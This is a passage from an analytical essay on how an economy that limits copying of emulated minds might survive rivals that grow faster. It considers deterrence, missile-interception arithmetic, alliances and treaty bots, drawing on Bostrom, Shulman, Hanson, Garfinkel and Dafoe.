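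A lax economy may be vulnerable to psychological attacks on its workforce. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological vulnerabilities, then exploit them in all the other copies. If copies of a few minds did most of the work in a lax economy, one successful attack could disable much of its workforce. The protecting economy would be less exposed if its limits on copying had kept its population more varied. But it could hardly develop such an attack itself without mistreating copies.

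### Deterrence against a rival that keeps growing

A small country that could not repel an invasion may still be able to deter one by making conquest too painful. Assadi observes that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 per cent of world output might have considerable leverage over a coalition with the other 95 per cent. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the South's political influence.

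A defence that only makes invasion harder fails once the attacker is large enough, but a deterrent can work against an attacker of any size if the attacker expects to lose more than it would gain. The deterrent therefore has to threaten something the attacker cannot easily replace. Suppose a protecting economy's arsenal could destroy half of a lax economy at the start of the race, and that the arsenal doubles every two months while the lax economy doubles every month. After a year the arsenal could destroy less than 1 per cent of the lax economy, which would grow back within hours. The threat would remain serious for longer if the lax economy's most valuable activities were in a few places. It would therefore help the protecting economy if most emulations crowded into a few enormous cities, as Hanson predicts, and hurt it if industry spread into space.

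The attacker might also disarm its victim by finding and destroying its weapons first, sabotaging the systems that control them, or shooting down its missiles. Assadi points out that if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world. If everyone could block them, a country with stronger conventional forces might conquer it instead.

Garfinkel and Dafoe consider missile defence a likely exception to the rule that defenders benefit when both sides spend heavily. Their example is a warship firing interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its target, about 500 of 1,000 missiles will get past 1,000 interceptors, and about 1,000 of 2,000 missiles will get past 2,000 interceptors. Equal growth in missiles and interceptors therefore favours whoever is launching the missiles, which in a nuclear exchange includes the country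 that retaliates.

A lax economy and a protecting one would not grow equally, however. By the same formula, 10,000 interceptors would let through only about one of 1,000 missiles. In less than seven months, a lax economy that doubled every month could gain that tenfold advantage over a rival that doubled every two months. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could surround a target with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and sometimes destroy one another. If they are right, a missile deterrent would last longer than this arithmetic suggests. Other means of retaliation, such as sabotage prepared in advance, might last longer still.

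Shulman's superorganisms would not be deterred by threats to kill their members, but they do have goals. In discussing criminal law, Bostrom and Shulman suggest punishing such groups by obstructing those goals instead of harming individuals. A deterrent could likewise threaten their hardware, their energy supplies or the saved states from which they make new copies. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked. Bostrom and Shulman note that it is unclear whether cyberattacks will become harder to trace, and that peace would be less stable if they did.

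A protecting government might also hesitate to carry out its threat of a nuclear strike on a lax economy, because most of the dead would be emulated workers, whom it presumably already regards as victims. Its rival might doubt that a country founded on concern for emulations would kill billions of them. A threat to strike factories and solar collectors would be more believable, and the strike would be less terrible if it spared the workers' backups.

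Even a perfect deterrent protects only what a country is prepared to fight over. It could preserve the protecting economy's territory and laws while the lax economy claimed the resources of space. Bostrom and Shulman think a society with access to those resources could eventually leave the others powerless in a conflict, so a country that relied on deterrence would still need an early treaty on space.

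### Allying with a stronger power

A protecting economy might survive even if it could not defeat or deter the strongest lax economy. In the shifting alliances that Bostrom expects, coalitions would compete for anyone still uncommitted, and some less efficient agents could get good terms from the eventual winner.

This would usually be a poor guarantee, since a winner no longer needs its weaker allies. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They might avoid fighting by splitting what they disagree about 60–40, but this would strengthen the favoured country, which could then make new demands. Between a lax and a protecting economy, the problem would arise even without a concession, because the lax economy's bargaining position improves every month.

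Bostrom suggests that scanning minds and controlling their motives might make commitments to an ally permanent and verifiable. Between states, the commitment might be a treaty bot, an AI built to enforce an agreement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated side could design the bot and the more sophisticated side could inspect it, which would make it harder for the more sophisticated side to hide a trap. This works only if the less sophisticated side can build a good enough bot, so a protecting economy would have to act before it fell too far behind in technology.

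The protecting economy would also have to act while it was still worth having as an ally. Suppose two lax economies each have an output of 100 and a protecting economy has 20. With the protecting economy's help, either lax economy would outweigh its rival by 120 to 100. If the lax economies double every month and the protecting one doubles every two months, then after ten months the protecting economy will have only about 0.6 for every 100 that each lax economy has, and neither will offer much for its support.

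Bostrom regards this route to safety as harmful and risky. Everyone would spend heavily on arms, many would probably die, and the argument assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. The coalition that emerged would enforce basic laws on its members and have no rivals, which would make it a kind of singleton. Bostrom would therefore prefer to create one without the war.
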